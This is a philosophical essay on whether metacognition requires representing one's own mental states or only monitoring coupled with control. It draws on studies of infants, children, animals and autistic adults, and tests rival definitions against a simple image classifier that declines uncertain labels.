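In 2007 Proust listed properties that distinguish metacognition from metarepresentation. One is causal contiguity, which means that the evaluation is in direct causal contact with the activity it evaluates, as a feeling of difficulty is with the reading that causes it. A metarepresentation can be about a belief the thinker has no such contact with, such as what Aristotle believed about eels. Metacognition also has epistemic transparency. A person finds out whether she knows the capital of Mongolia by thinking about Mongolia, not about her mind. With metarepresentation, she can report that a physicist accepts a theory even if she doesn't understand the theory or have any view of it.

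Procedural reflexivity is what the 2003 comment calls process-reflexivity. A feeling of uncertainty concerns the agent's own activity because the mechanism's only input is feedback from that activity. The agent therefore doesn't need to represent whose activity it is. In the thought "I believe that the shop is shut", the word "I" has to indicate whose belief it is, and someone could replace it with another person's name.

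Metarepresentation has features that metacognition lacks. It is recursive without limit, so Ann can think that Bob thinks that she thinks the shop is shut. It is also inferentially promiscuous, meaning that it can combine with anything else one believes in drawing inferences. If Ann knows that the shop is shut and that Bob believes it is open, she can work out that he is on his way there, that he will come back with nothing, and that she had better start cooking. A feeling of uncertainty, by contrast, does little more than prompt her to check the opening hours.

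These contrasts are good reason to think that feeling unsure and judging that one is unsure are different kinds of state. But an attributivist could accept all of the contrasts and still reserve the word "metacognition" for the judgment. Proust therefore also relies on evidence that children evaluate and regulate their thinking well before they can attribute mental states to themselves.

### Infants and young children

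In *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (2016), Goupil and Kouider tested 29 infants aged 18 months. Each infant watched an experimenter hide a toy in one of two boxes. A curtain then closed for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds, and when it opened the infant pointed to a box and could search it. The experimenters had put the toy in a pocket out of reach, so even infants who chose correctly found nothing and eventually gave up. The infants searched longer when they had pointed to the right box. The experiments on rats that waited for water used the same logic.

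An infant with a strong memory of where the toy went might simply search longer, without evaluating anything. Goupil and Kouider argue that in that case searches should have become shorter as the delay grew and the memory faded. They found no such overall effect. Search length depended on pointing accuracy after the 3-second delay, the only one at which the infants pointed correctly more often than chance, but not after the longer delays. The argument has some force, but each infant had only eight test trials, so the study could have missed a modest effect of delay. Memories also vary in strength from trial to trial at the same delay, and stronger ones would produce both more correct pointing and longer searches.

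A second experiment gave 22 infants a choice. On half the trials they received a box that they could not open, and they could either ask a parent to open it or reach for the other box. After a 3-second delay, they tended to ask for help when they had pointed correctly and to switch when they had not. An internal evaluation seems to have changed the infants' next action, which was quite unlike the pointing. In a related study, 20-month-olds turned to a parent for help when they could not remember where a toy was.

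The youngest participants were 55 twelve-month-old infants. A face flashed on the left or right of a screen for between 50 and 300 milliseconds and later reappeared in full view in the same place. Infants who had looked towards the correct side kept looking there longer than those who had looked towards the wrong side, but only when the first face had lasted at least 200 milliseconds. At those durations, wrong looks also produced a stronger negative electrical signal over the front of the head. Adults show a similar signal about 100 milliseconds after a mistake, while the infants showed it after about 400. The infants had no outside information that they had made an error, so their brains must have registered it internally. But Goupil and Kouider could not establish how the signal was related to how long the infants kept looking, so it is evidence of monitoring but not of a coupling between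 monitoring and control.

Three-year-olds can talk, so researchers can compare what they do with what they report. In an opt-out test by Balcomb and Gerken (2008), children of about three and a half could skip memory questions. On a later test without that option, they were more accurate on the questions they had accepted than on those they had skipped. Paulus, Proust and Sodian (2013), in *Examining implicit metacognition in 3.5-year-old children*, taught children of the same age pairs of animals and objects. The children chose each animal's partner from four possibilities and then rated their confidence on a row of five smileys. Their ratings were no higher when they had remembered correctly. But they looked longer at the confident smileys after right answers, and their pupils widened only for items they had remembered correctly.

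Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015), in *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, tested directly for a link between procedural metacognition and theory of mind. They showed 82 children twelve pictures blurred into mosaics at four levels of difficulty. For each picture, the children could press a red button to skip it or a green button if they recognised it, in which case they had to name it. Later they were asked to name all twelve. The same children took three false-belief tasks, a standard test of theory of mind. In one, a character puts an object away and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look on returning. Even three-year-olds chose sensibly which pictures to name and which to skip, and the children's success with the pictures showed no relation to their success in the false-belief tasks.

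This is what one would expect if procedural metacognition develops separately, but the design does not show that it does. During the warm-up, the experimenter told the children to press green "if you know what it is" and red if they did not, so the explanation of the task used a mental concept. A three-year-old may take this to mean only "if you can say its name". She may also understand what it is not to know something before she understands how someone can believe something false, in which case the false-belief tasks would test for the wrong concept.

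Lyons and Ghetti (2013) drew the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. Children aged three to five saw two degraded drawings and either picked the one that showed, for example, a bed, or declined to pick. They also rated their confidence. According to Bernard and colleagues, the children declined mainly when they reported being uncertain, with no significant differences between age groups. Lyons and Ghetti took this as a sign that children rely on introspection when they decide whether to answer. Proust objects that the children had first been trained, with feedback, to use the confidence scale, which may have taught them to attach words to feelings they already had. This objection is reasonable but limited, because if a little training is enough for three-year-olds to report their uncertainty accurately, they must already be close to being able to represent it. The infants are therefore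 better evidence for Proust, since nobody supposes that a 12-month-old can report a belief.

### Feeling unsure with nothing to do about it

Suppose a candidate in an oral exam feels unsure of an answer but has to give it anyway, because the exam allows no passes and gives every question the same time. As with Hart's subjects, the feeling changes nothing she does. If monitoring had to actually alter one's thinking to count as metacognition, she would have none at that moment, and neither would Foote and Crystal's rats whenever only one hole lit up. The three-year-olds who looked at the smileys would also be excluded, since their looks and pupils are not known to have regulated anything, yet Proust counts these as evidence of metacognitive monitoring. A constitutive reading that demands actual control is therefore too strict even for Proust, its chief defender.

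Not all of Proust's definitions require control. In the interview with Marshall and the 2013 book, Proust defines metacognition as a set of capacities by which one subsystem of the mind evaluates or describes another while it is operating. This definition does not mention control, and the candidate easily meets it. In 2019 Proust preferred to speak of abilities to control and monitor one's own cognitive activity, which requires the candidate to be capable of control as well.

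The argument from activity-dependence gives no reason to prefer one of these definitions. It shows that monitoring depends on the activity monitored, whereas the coupling is the dependence of control on monitoring. The candidate is fully engaged in remembering and gets all the usual cues from it. She could also learn to read those cues without control, because hearing the right answers afterwards would be enough to teach her how her feelings relate to her results. Proust's theory instead ties monitoring to control through its account of feelings. An unpleasant feeling of uncertainty makes the candidate want to stop or move on, and she keeps wanting to even though the rules prevent it.

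That suggests reading the coupling as a disposition. The candidate would pass if passes were allowed, just as a glass wrapped in foam would break if it were unwrapped and dropped. An examiner can easily test for this disposition by allowing passes. But almost any system that carries information about its own performance would act on that information if an engineer rewired it, so the reading has to hold the system fixed and vary only its circumstances. The candidate then clearly has the coupling, but the case of Lak and colleagues' rats is less clear. If inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex left a rat's estimate of confidence intact but cut it off from the decision to wait, no change in the rat's surroundings would have restored the connection, and on this reading the rat would have had no metacognition in that task until the drug wore off.

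If we treat the coupling as a function, a system can still have metacognition when its monitoring no longer guides control. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we call it a failing heart. Likewise, if the rat's estimate exists because similar estimates guided waiting in the past, it still has that function when the connection is broken, and the rat has metacognition that isn't working. Proust favours a reading of this kind, and says that metacognition is "defined by its specific function rather than by its control structure". On this reading, present behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a system has metacognition. Proust accepts that claims about function need support from regularities in behaviour and from the way the brain implements them. The history of learning or evolution behind a signal would also matter.

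A system could monitor itself accurately from the start without ever being connected to anything it could control, like the one in Nelson and Narens's diagram whose upper component only receives information. It would have no disposition to act on its estimates, and guiding action would never have been their function, so it would lack the coupling on either reading. Someone who holds that the coupling is part of metacognition has to deny that this system is metacognitive, even though its estimates may be as accurate as the candidate's and may come from the same cues.

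## Metacognition as the representation of one's own mental states

On the evidential reading, a system that monitors itself accurately but controls nothing can still have metacognition, as long as it represents its own mental states. Carrying information about them is not enough. A student's pulse may rise whenever she is unsure of an answer, but she doesn't represent her uncertainty just by having a fast pulse.

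People who accept this reading disagree about what such a representation requires. Carruthers and Perner hold that a creature has metacognition only if it has the concepts to think of itself as knowing, remembering or being unsure. J. David Smith and colleagues, who ran the dolphin experiment, allow for degrees of self-awareness. On this more lenient view, which Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019) describe in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, an animal might be aware of its uncertainty in something like the way it perceives things, without having a concept of uncertainty.

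They also disagree about the evidence. Smith et al. (2019) recall wanting to know at what cognitive level humans and animals feel doubt, and hoping the experiments would shed light on animal consciousness. They took adaptive opting out as good evidence that an animal is aware of its own uncertainty. According to Proust, many developmental psychologists rejected this because it seemed to conflict with Flavell's theory and with the etymology of "metacognition". The appeal to etymology is weak, but Carruthers and Perner have a stronger objection, which is that an animal could behave in exactly this way while thinking only about the world and the task.

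### Turning mindreading on oneself

Carruthers's doubts fit a general theory of self-knowledge that he set out in 2009 and 2011. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020) explain in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* that, on this theory, mindreading (another name for theory of mind, especially when applied to other people) evolved for social purposes, and we know our own minds by turning the same system on ourselves. If a woman mutters "Where are my keys?" and walks to the hall table, her husband can infer that she thinks they might be there. On Carruthers's theory, she infers this in the same way but has more evidence, including her inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. In the comments on *How does metacognition work?*, Proust calls this theory "strongly incompatible" with her own.

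The animal results matter for Carruthers's theory because there is no evidence that macaques can represent what other macaques know or believe. If they could represent their own uncertainty, self-knowledge would not depend on mindreading. Two rival theories could easily accommodate that. Alvin Goldman holds that awareness of one's own mind comes first, and that we understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich hold that we have separate systems for the two tasks. Carruthers therefore has a motive to look for another explanation of the monkeys' behaviour, though that is no reason to think the explanation is wrong.

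### Opting out without thinking about one's mind

In 2008 Carruthers tried to explain the behaviour with beliefs and desires of different strengths. These did not explain everything, so he added a gate-keeping mechanism. When an animal has two conflicting plans of nearly equal strength, the mechanism stops it from acting on the stronger one and makes it look for more information. The mechanism responds to the conflict without representing the plans as plans. But it monitors the decision and changes what the animal does next, so on the constitutive reading it could count as metacognitive.

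Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie gave a different explanation in 2012, based on feelings. Suppose a monkey has to classify a display of dots as sparse or dense. It first imagines pressing the "dense" key. If the display is close to the boundary, the monkey's experience of the task makes this action seem unlikely to succeed, which produces a bad feeling about it. The same happens when it imagines pressing the "sparse" key. Declining feels neutral or mildly good, so the monkey declines. Its uncertainty affects its choice, but it doesn't have to be aware of being uncertain, just as a diner can be put off by oysters without thinking about her own disgust.

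Proust also explains opting out by an unpleasant feeling, but takes the feeling to evaluate the monkey's own cognitive activity, whereas Carruthers takes it to evaluate pressing a key. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition* (2014), Carruthers cites a finding by Smith and colleagues that monkeys use the uncertainty response less well when another task occupies their attention. We would expect this if monkeys have to rehearse actions in working memory, which holds what is currently in mind, but also on any other account on which opting out takes attention, including Smith's. The finding therefore doesn't favour either interpretation of the feeling.

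Carruthers explains the memory tests differently. He argues that a monkey could decide whether to take a test by thinking only about what was on the screen, and not about its own memory. A person who took Hampton's test might say that she accepted it if she could recall the picture and otherwise declined. Her report is metarepresentational because it mentions recalling, but he argues that the strategy it describes need not be. She could have followed the rule "Take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever her memory image shows. A monkey could do the same by asking itself, in effect, "What was on the screen?" If an image of a bird came to mind, the monkey would take the test, and if nothing came to mind, it would decline.

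This explains why Hampton's monkeys declined when they had seen no picture, which the payoff learner could not explain. The rule is less straightforward when a monkey has seen a picture and forgotten it. That monkey should decline and one that remembers the picture should accept, but both saw a picture, so what was on the screen can't distinguish them. Only the monkey that remembers has a vivid enough image. Carruthers can reply that the image triggers the decision without the monkey representing the image, much as seeing a green light can make a driver go without her thinking about her eyesight. That seems right, so the strategy need not involve metarepresentation. But it does involve monitoring, because the monkey's choice depends on the state of its memory.

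Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, extend this approach to animals that look for information. They attribute the search to a motivation like curiosity, which directs the animal's questions at its environment. The monkeys that bent down to look into tubes may thus have been asking where the food was, not whether they knew where it was. They explain opting out by first-order estimates of risk, though Carruthers and Williams took a somewhat different position in 2022.

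*Submetacognition* (2026), a conference abstract, suggests, more radically, that we rarely if ever need to represent our own mental states to act flexibly. It builds on Cecilia Heyes's idea of "submentalising", according to which an ape can deceive a rival by tracking where the rival is looking, without representing what the rival thinks. In the same way, animals, including people, could guide their actions by tracking their own behaviour.

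Hampton had already listed an animal's own behaviour among the cues that experimenters must rule out, and the best experiments, such as Hampton's with monkeys and Lak and colleagues' with rats, leave the animal little behaviour to use as a cue. *Submetacognition* might avoid this problem because it allows for "inner observation" of behavioural states. But if some of those states are ones that nobody else could observe, they begin to resemble the internal cues in Proust's account.

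### Carruthers's prediction about autism

In a 2014 commentary on an article by Smith and colleagues, Carruthers agreed with their criticism of explanations that reduce the monkeys' behaviour to associative learning, but objected that they used "metacognition" for two different kinds of process. Executive processes monitor and control other cognitive processes without representing them as mental states. They direct attention, resolve conflicts, search memory and manipulate the contents of working memory. The other kind of process represents one's own mental states. Carruthers thought the animal data strongly supported executive control, and urged everyone to stop using the word "metacognition" and study the two kinds of process separately.

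In people, using a memory and representing it as a memory usually occur together. The contents of working memory are available to many systems in the brain, including the mindreading system, which may classify a memory as a memory. Carruthers doubts that a memory has to be classified to be useful. Autistic people often have severe difficulty with metarepresentation but can still retrieve and use memories. Carruthers therefore predicted that people with poor metarepresentation, such as some people with autism or schizophrenia, would opt out sensibly when uncertain but would be worse at judging how uncertain they were.

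Nicholson and colleagues, including Carruthers, tested this in 2019 with 21 autistic adults and 22 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. In the opt-out task, participants saw two lines, or two patches of dots, and were asked to click the longer line or the patch with more dots. They gained ten pence for a right answer, lost ten pence for a wrong one, and could skip the trial by clicking an arrow. In the other task they could not skip, but after each choice they answered yes or no to "Are you confident?"

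Both groups skipped harder trials than they accepted, and Nicholson and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the groups chose which trials to skip. The autistic adults judged the lines and dots about as well as the other group, but their confidence judgments were significantly less accurate. In both groups, people who did better on tests of mindreading also gave more accurate confidence judgments. How well people chose which trials to skip was not related to their mindreading scores or to the accuracy of their confidence judgments.

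The opt-out result is the weaker of the two. The autistic adults skipped only 6 per cent of trials on average, fewer than four out of 60, and the comparison group skipped 13 per cent. Measures based on so few choices are noisy, and noise can hide both a difference between groups and a correlation between tasks. The payoffs probably discouraged skipping, because skipping never earned more on average than guessing, as in Foote and Crystal's experiment with rats.

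In a second study, Nicholson and colleagues avoided the problem of rare choices by using bets, as Kornell and colleagues had done with monkeys. They compared 25 autistic children and adolescents with 25 others, aged about 13 on average. Participants judged which of two patches was lighter or more densely dotted. In one task, they then clicked on a triangle, which won 30 points if they had chosen correctly and lost 30 if they had not, or a circle, which won or lost ten. In the other task, they answered the question "Are you confident?", where "yes" had the same payoffs as the triangle and "no" the same as the circle. The researchers measured how well the bets or answers distinguished right choices from wrong ones, allowing for how well each participant could tell the patches apart. The autistic participants did worse than the others with the question, but not with the shapes.

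They may simply have understood the word "confident" differently. To test the link with mindreading in another way, Nicholson and colleagues had non-autistic adults do each task alongside a second one that required mindreading. The mindreading task made their answers about confidence less accurate but did not affect their bets. A third experiment used other secondary tasks to check whether any distraction would have the same effect. The researchers concluded that confidence judgments and mindreading draw on the same resources.

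The results therefore fit Carruthers's prediction. They count against the view that animals and people opt out because of the same awareness of uncertainty that people report. They suggest that people can opt out without metarepresentation, which makes it more plausible that monkeys do too. But they don't count against Proust. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that the opt-out and betting tasks don't test metacognition, whereas Proust could say that they test procedural metacognition, which is intact in autism.

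### Difficulty as a feature of the task

Young children who are asked whether they know what is in a box often guess, and until some time between ages four and six they cannot say whether they were guessing. *Metacognition of Ignorance*, the abstract of a 2011 talk, considers two explanations. The children may not understand the word "know", or they may have no idea what they know. Much younger children and many animals look for more information, or opt out, when they don't know something. This supports the first explanation only if the behaviour depends on reflecting on one's own mental states.

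Perner argued in 2012 that a monkey may not need to represent its own mental states to opt out of a trial. Langland-Hassan sets out the argument in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* (2014). A monkey that opts out may have judged that the trial is difficult, which it can do without thinking about itself. This would also explain why monkeys carry the behaviour over to new pictures and new tasks, since those can be difficult too. How difficult a trial seems depends on the monkey's abilities, but that doesn't make the judgment one about the monkey itself. Similarly, how hot a room seems depends on the speaker's body, yet we don't take "This room is hot" to be a statement about the speaker's mind.

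A rat that perceives an odour mixture as nearly even may be judging the mixture, even though the reason for its judgment lies in its own perception. One could object that difficulty is not a property of the task itself, since Lak and colleagues' rats waited for different lengths of time after the same mixture, depending on how they had perceived it on that trial. But the comparison with heat still works. A man who has just run upstairs may find a room hot that was comfortable for him an hour earlier, and his judgment is still about the room even though it reflects the state of his body.

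In her 2013 book, Proust adopts Hampton's requirement that the animal not rely on cues in the environment. Langland-Hassan points out that if difficulty is such a cue, the existing experiments fail the requirement, and if it isn't, we need to know why the heat of a room is one. He finds no answer in the book. Proust does say that the information used to make a decision differs from the information used to assess one's uncertainty. In the accumulator model, for example, the monkey decides between sparse and dense at the first level, and the second level adjusts how much evidence it needs. But one could equally describe the second level as working out how difficult a trial can be before it stops being worth answering. The two descriptions apply to the same process and predict the same choices, so an opt-out experiment cannot distinguish them.

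Langland-Hassan suggests accepting Perner's description but arguing that judgments of difficulty still matter to metacognition. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed that a person can find out whether she believes that it is raining by considering whether it is raining. This doesn't tell her how to discover that she has no opinion. Langland-Hassan proposes a rule for that case: if a question is very difficult, believe that you don't know the answer. She has to judge the difficulty by trying the question herself, since a question that is hard for most people can be easy for her. A monkey could judge the difficulty, but it would need the concept of knowledge to conclude that it doesn't know the answer.

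This makes the monkeys' ability an ingredient of metacognition, which is less than Smith and colleagues claimed for it. Proust calls self-knowledge of the kind Evans described "very shallow". Langland-Hassan replies by asking what a deeper kind would enable anyone to do, and notes that there seemed to be no non-verbal test for it. The lack of a test is also a problem for the evidential reading, because if a creature can perform every non-verbal task equally well without representing its own mental states, its non-verbal behaviour cannot be strong evidence that it represents them.

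### Feelings that people take to be about themselves

There is better evidence that people use self-attribution. In *The Meanings of Metacognition*, Nagel (2014) agrees with Proust that feelings such as fluency, the sense that something is easy to process, help people regulate their thinking. But she argues that these feelings help only when people connect them with mental states they attribute to themselves.

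Her main example is a 1991 study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, who asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively and felt at ease. Most people find it fairly easy to think of six and hard to think of twelve. Participants who had recalled twelve then rated themselves as less assertive than those who had recalled six, presumably because they thought an assertive person would not have found it so hard.

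In another experiment, people did the recall task while listening to music that they were told would either help or hinder recall. Those who had to find twelve examples and could blame the music for their difficulty no longer rated themselves as less assertive. The task was as hard as before, but they no longer took the difficulty to reveal anything about themselves, so the effect of the feeling depended on what they thought it was about.

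Nagel also cites work by Christian Unkelbach on the tendency to judge a statement true if it is easy to read. After a short training period in which the statements in high-contrast colours were false, people began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. They still did so when all the statements were in black on white and some were easier to process only because they had flashed on the screen earlier. Nagel concludes that people learn what this ease, or fluency, means, and compares this to a cat learning that the sound of a can opener means food.

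The comparison supports Proust's view more than Nagel's. A cat can learn what the sound means without thinking about its hearing, so people might learn what fluency means without thinking about their memory. Unkelbach's participants did not report being aware that the colours affected their judgments. This doesn't prove that they attributed no mental states to themselves, but it makes it plausible that their judgments came from an association between ease and falsehood.

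Proust argued against self-attribution in her 2013 book, on the grounds that people use a feeling of fluency for many kinds of judgments, including ones for which it is a bad guide. For instance, they overestimate how well they will later remember what is easy to study now. If the feeling represented a particular mental state, such as remembering, people should rely on it only when judging that state. Nagel replies that a feeling need not represent any particular state by itself. People may still have to take it to be about a particular state before it can guide them, and they may be wrong about which one.

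This reply answers Proust's argument, but it leaves open whether feelings also guide people in other ways. The distracted people in Nussinson and Koriat's anagram experiment could have based their predictions on how easy the anagrams seemed, without thinking about their own minds. Schwarz's music experiment shows that people can discount a feeling by thinking about its source. The anagram results suggest that the feeling still affects their judgment when they don't think about its source.

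Nagel is more sceptical about animals. Because people are conscious of searching for a word, they can decide whether to keep trying or turn to something else. It is less clear what a similar feeling would do for an animal with few such options. She cites Nate Kornell, whose own experiments had monkeys bet on their answers. In 2014 Kornell answered "Probably not" to the question of whether animals monitor certainty.

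### How much control should change an observer's mind

The dispute about evidence comes down to how likely adaptive control is without metarepresentation. The following numbers are invented. Before seeing any experiments, a psychologist gives a probability of 0.2 that monkeys represent their own uncertainty. If they do, she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that they will opt out adaptively. If they don't, she still puts the chance at 0.6, because they could be responding to payoffs, to learned cues or to the difficulty of the task. The monkeys then opt out adaptively. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that they represent their uncertainty is now

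(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27.

This is only slightly higher than before. Suppose instead that a better experiment rules out most of the other explanations, so that monkeys without metarepresentation would have only a 0.15 chance of passing. The same calculation gives

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.6.

Carruthers and Perner would deny that existing experiments have reduced the figure that much. New pictures and delayed rewards make it harder for a monkey to succeed by using learned cues, but a monkey that feels bad about pressing a key, or judges that a trial is difficult, would still pass. If better controls reduced the figure only from 0.6 to 0.5, the psychologist's credence should be about 0.31.

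Repeating the experiment may not help much either, because a monkey that passes one experiment of the first kind by judging difficulty will probably pass others in the same way. If four such experiments were independent, passing all of them would raise the probability from 0.2 to about 0.56. Since they probably aren't, passing all four may raise it little more than passing one.

If the monkeys in the first experiment did not opt out adaptively, the probability that they represent their uncertainty would fall to about 0.06. It would stay above zero because the monkeys might represent their uncertainty but fail to use it, or might have no reason to opt out.

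## The objection that too many systems would count

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. Suppose that one for pets gives a blurred photograph scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for rabbit. To turn such scores into probabilities, programmers usually apply the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total. For cat,

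p = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0 + e^0.1) ≈ 7.39 / 11.21 ≈ 0.66,

and the same calculation gives about 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for rabbit. The program labels the photograph "cat".

If the training has gone reasonably well, the program will mislabel pictures with a top probability near 0.66 more often than those with one near 0.99. The top probability therefore carries information about how well the classification is going, which is all that monitoring requires. But the program would print "cat" whether that probability was 0.66 or 0.99, so it has no control.

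Now a programmer adds the line "decline if the top value is below 0.7". That threshold could make commercial sense. If a wrong label costs £10 and sending a picture to a human checker costs £3, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × £10, where p is the probability that the label is right. This is more than £3 whenever p is below 0.7. The expected cost for the blurred photograph is about £3.40, so the program declines. With a cat score of 2.2 instead of 2.0, the top probability would have been just over 0.70 and the program would have answered. Withholding an answer is a form of control, and here it depends on what the program monitors. If this coupling is all that metacognition requires, adding that line gives the program metacognition.

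The declining classifier closely resembles the payoff learner from the animal literature, and it should pass an opt-out test easily. It would decline hard pictures more often than easy ones and be more accurate on the pictures it accepted than on pictures it had to label.

The program also does well on Hampton's conditions, which Proust restates as seven rules. It meets all four rules about the structure of the task, since its labels can be right or wrong, its accuracy varies, and declining to label a picture is a second behaviour that improves its record. It doesn't rely on its own hesitation, because it takes the same number of steps for every picture. It doesn't depend on familiar stimuli either, since it would decline a blurred picture it had never processed. It always treats the same picture in the same way, whereas Lak and colleagues' rats waited for different lengths of time after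 the same odour, but adding a little random noise to the scores would remove that difference.

The rule against competition between responses is harder to apply, because two descriptions fit the same line of code. We can describe the program as checking its top probability against a standard, or as treating declining as a fourth response with a constant strength of 0.7 and making whichever response is strongest. Smith and colleagues' 2008 model, which was meant to show that animals could opt out without metacognition, works in the second way.

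### Fly-swatting and the weighting of the senses

Langland-Hassan raised the same worry about living systems in a 2014 symposium on Proust's book. He objected that the control processes in Proust's explanation of animal behaviour are common throughout cognition and may have nothing to do with an animal's awareness of its own mind. When someone swats a fly, for example, the brain predicts where the hand will go, compares the prediction with sensory feedback and corrects the movement. If it were enough for one process to monitor or calibrate another, Langland-Hassan wrote, "fly-swatting and jump-roping become metacognitive events". He added in a footnote that the question was more delicate than he could address there.

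He was arguing directly against the idea that an animal has metacognition if it represents its own mental states without concepts, which Proust doesn't claim. But the example is at least as much of a problem for anyone who relies on coupling alone, because the comparison between predicted and actual movement carries information about how the movement is going and also changes the movement. Proust's accumulator model, in which a second level adjusts the first, has a similar structure.

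Carruthers took the objection further. According to Proust, he worried that if this kind of predictive control counts as metacognition, so do the motor system, the emotions and the system that combines the senses. In 2018 he considered the suggestion that curiosity is implicitly metacognitive because a curious animal has to detect its own ignorance. He wrote that one could call that metacognition, "but it completely trivializes the notion".

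Later accounts credit Nagel with the example of keeping one's balance. The example in Nagel's paper is in fact the combining of the senses, and she uses it to show what Proust's definition leaves out. People rely more on touch and hearing as it gets dark, and the weight they give each sense reflects its current precision almost perfectly. The standard formula gives each sense a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its errors. Suppose that someone is judging the width of a box, and that her errors are typically 1 centimetre by sight and 2 by touch. Then the weight of sight is

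(1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.8.

If sight suggests 10 centimetres and touch suggests 12, her combined estimate is 10.4. If her errors by sight grow to 4 centimetres in dim light, the weight of sight drops to 0.2 and the estimate moves to 11.6.

According to research Nagel describes, the brain can give less weight to an unreliable sense without assessing how reliable it is. When vision is noisy, a wider spread of neurons fires in response to what a person sees, which automatically reduces vision's influence on the combined estimate. Nagel concludes that the process isn't metacognitive on anyone's view, since no further system evaluates perception. But the process carries information about how well each sense is working, and that information changes how perception proceeds, so a requirement of coupling alone would count it as metacognitive.

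### A separate evaluator

Nagel's conclusion depends on Proust's requirement that one cognitive subsystem evaluate or represent another. This requirement excludes the weighting of the senses if the research Nagel cites is right about how the brain weights them. Michaelian (2015), in a review of *The Philosophy of Metacognition*, quotes Proust's full definition, including the condition that the evaluation happen "in a context-sensitive way".

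Requiring separate subsystems doesn't exclude the classifier that declines to label some pictures. One part of the program produces the probabilities, and another compares the highest of them with 0.7. If a single comparison seems too simple to count as a subsystem, the programmer could move it to a separate program on another computer, and the classifier would decline the same pictures.

Context-sensitivity is nearly as easy to add. The programmer could raise the threshold by 0.02 after every wrong answer and lower it by 0.005 after every right one. The threshold would then tend to settle where one answer in five was wrong, because 0.2 × 0.02 equals 0.8 × 0.005. If the pictures became harder, the threshold would rise.

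The requirement may be more of a problem in the case of monkeys. Kiani and Shadlen found that the same parietal neurons represent a monkey's decision and its confidence in that decision, which is more like Nagel's account of the senses than like one system evaluating another. Presumably some other part of the brain uses this confidence when the monkey takes a sure bet, but some other part also uses the combined estimate of the senses when a person picks up a box. To separate the two cases, we would need a criterion for when using information counts as evaluation, which the definition doesn't provide.

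### Information as the goal of control

Proust has also argued that whether control is metacognitive depends on its purpose. In the comments on *How does metacognition work?*, a novelist asked whether squinting is metacognitive. Proust answered that it is, because someone who squints is trying to see better, and her squinting expresses an assessment of how well she sees, whether or not she notices that she is doing it.

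Proust anticipated that this answer invites a slippery slope. The pupil reflex also monitors the amount of light falling on the eye and adjusts the pupil's size in response. Proust excludes it on the ground that it serves to protect the eye, not to gain information. Similarly, Proust says that every adaptive control mechanism in the brain needs calibrating, but only those that aim to control and adjust to the value of information are metacognitive.

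This reply handles Langland-Hassan's examples well. Proust points out that someone about to jump ordinarily asks "Can I jump?", not "Do I know enough about the situation to jump?" The same goes for swatting flies and keeping one's balance, though dancers and actors are exceptions because they have to assess the accuracy of their movements. A thermostat doesn't count as metacognitive either, because what it regulates is the temperature of a room.

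The pupil is a less convincing case. It widens in dim light, which helps us see but doesn't protect the eye. If the reflex serves partly to help us see, then information is one of its goals. The only goal of weighting the senses is accurate information, so Proust needs a different reason to exclude it.

In the same discussion, the novelist said that when he checks on his daughter at night, he slows down or turns on the hall light, so the experience of darkness makes him take account of how well he can see. He asked what evidence could show whether such an experience concerns the quality of his vision or of the light. Proust replied that a person can learn to switch on a light when it is dark without assessing how likely she is to misperceive anything, and that neuroscientists should in principle be able to tell whether a brain is making that assessment or only using the learned response.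 The novelist's question is close to Perner's suggestion that a monkey may be judging the difficulty of a trial and not its own uncertainty.

The classifier gives some reason to doubt that. We can inspect every step of the program and still be unable to tell whether 0.66 is the probability that the photograph shows a cat or the probability that the label "cat" is correct. The number is the same on either interpretation, and the program uses it in the same way. Proust could answer that the correct interpretation depends on the number's function, and that 0.66 concerns the program's performance if the added line uses it to avoid errors.

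On that view, the declining classifier seems to meet the requirement, because it produces information about pictures and keeps wrong labels out of the files by declining. It is an open question whether keeping them out is the program's own goal or only the goal of the person who chose the 0.7 threshold.

### Control by the whole agent

In the 2019 article, Proust says that metacognition is "a person-level control", meaning that the agent exercises it, not a mechanism inside the agent. Proust therefore excludes the weighting of the senses as "altogether subpersonal". Such automatic mechanisms are fast and take little effort, whereas metacognition is effortful and tends to occur when an agent meets an unexpected obstacle.

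If the distinction is between a whole system and its parts, the declining classifier falls on the whole-system side, because the whole program does the declining. But Proust also holds that the cues behind metacognition don't "blindly drive decision-making", because they produce feelings that the agent can act on or ignore. A student who feels that she has understood a page may still read it again because she has been overconfident before. In the classifier, the top probability alone determines whether the program declines.

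The programmer could add an exception, so that the program answers anyway if more than a hundred pictures are waiting for the human checker. A top probability of 0.66 would then lead to different actions in different circumstances. This is still very different from a student overruling a feeling for a reason, but it isn't clear that monkeys do that either.

Apes and monkeys do combine their chances of success with other considerations. Proust describes a 2015 study by Beran and colleagues in which chimpanzees did a matching task on a computer. The food for a right answer came from a dispenser some distance away, and they lost it if they arrived too late. A delayed sound confirmed that there was food to collect, but a chimpanzee that waited for the sound had to make a much greater effort to get there in time. The chimpanzees adjusted how early they set off to how certain they were of their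 answers. The payoff learner and the declining classifier also combine probabilities with possible losses, so programs can have the kind of flexibility that the study establishes.

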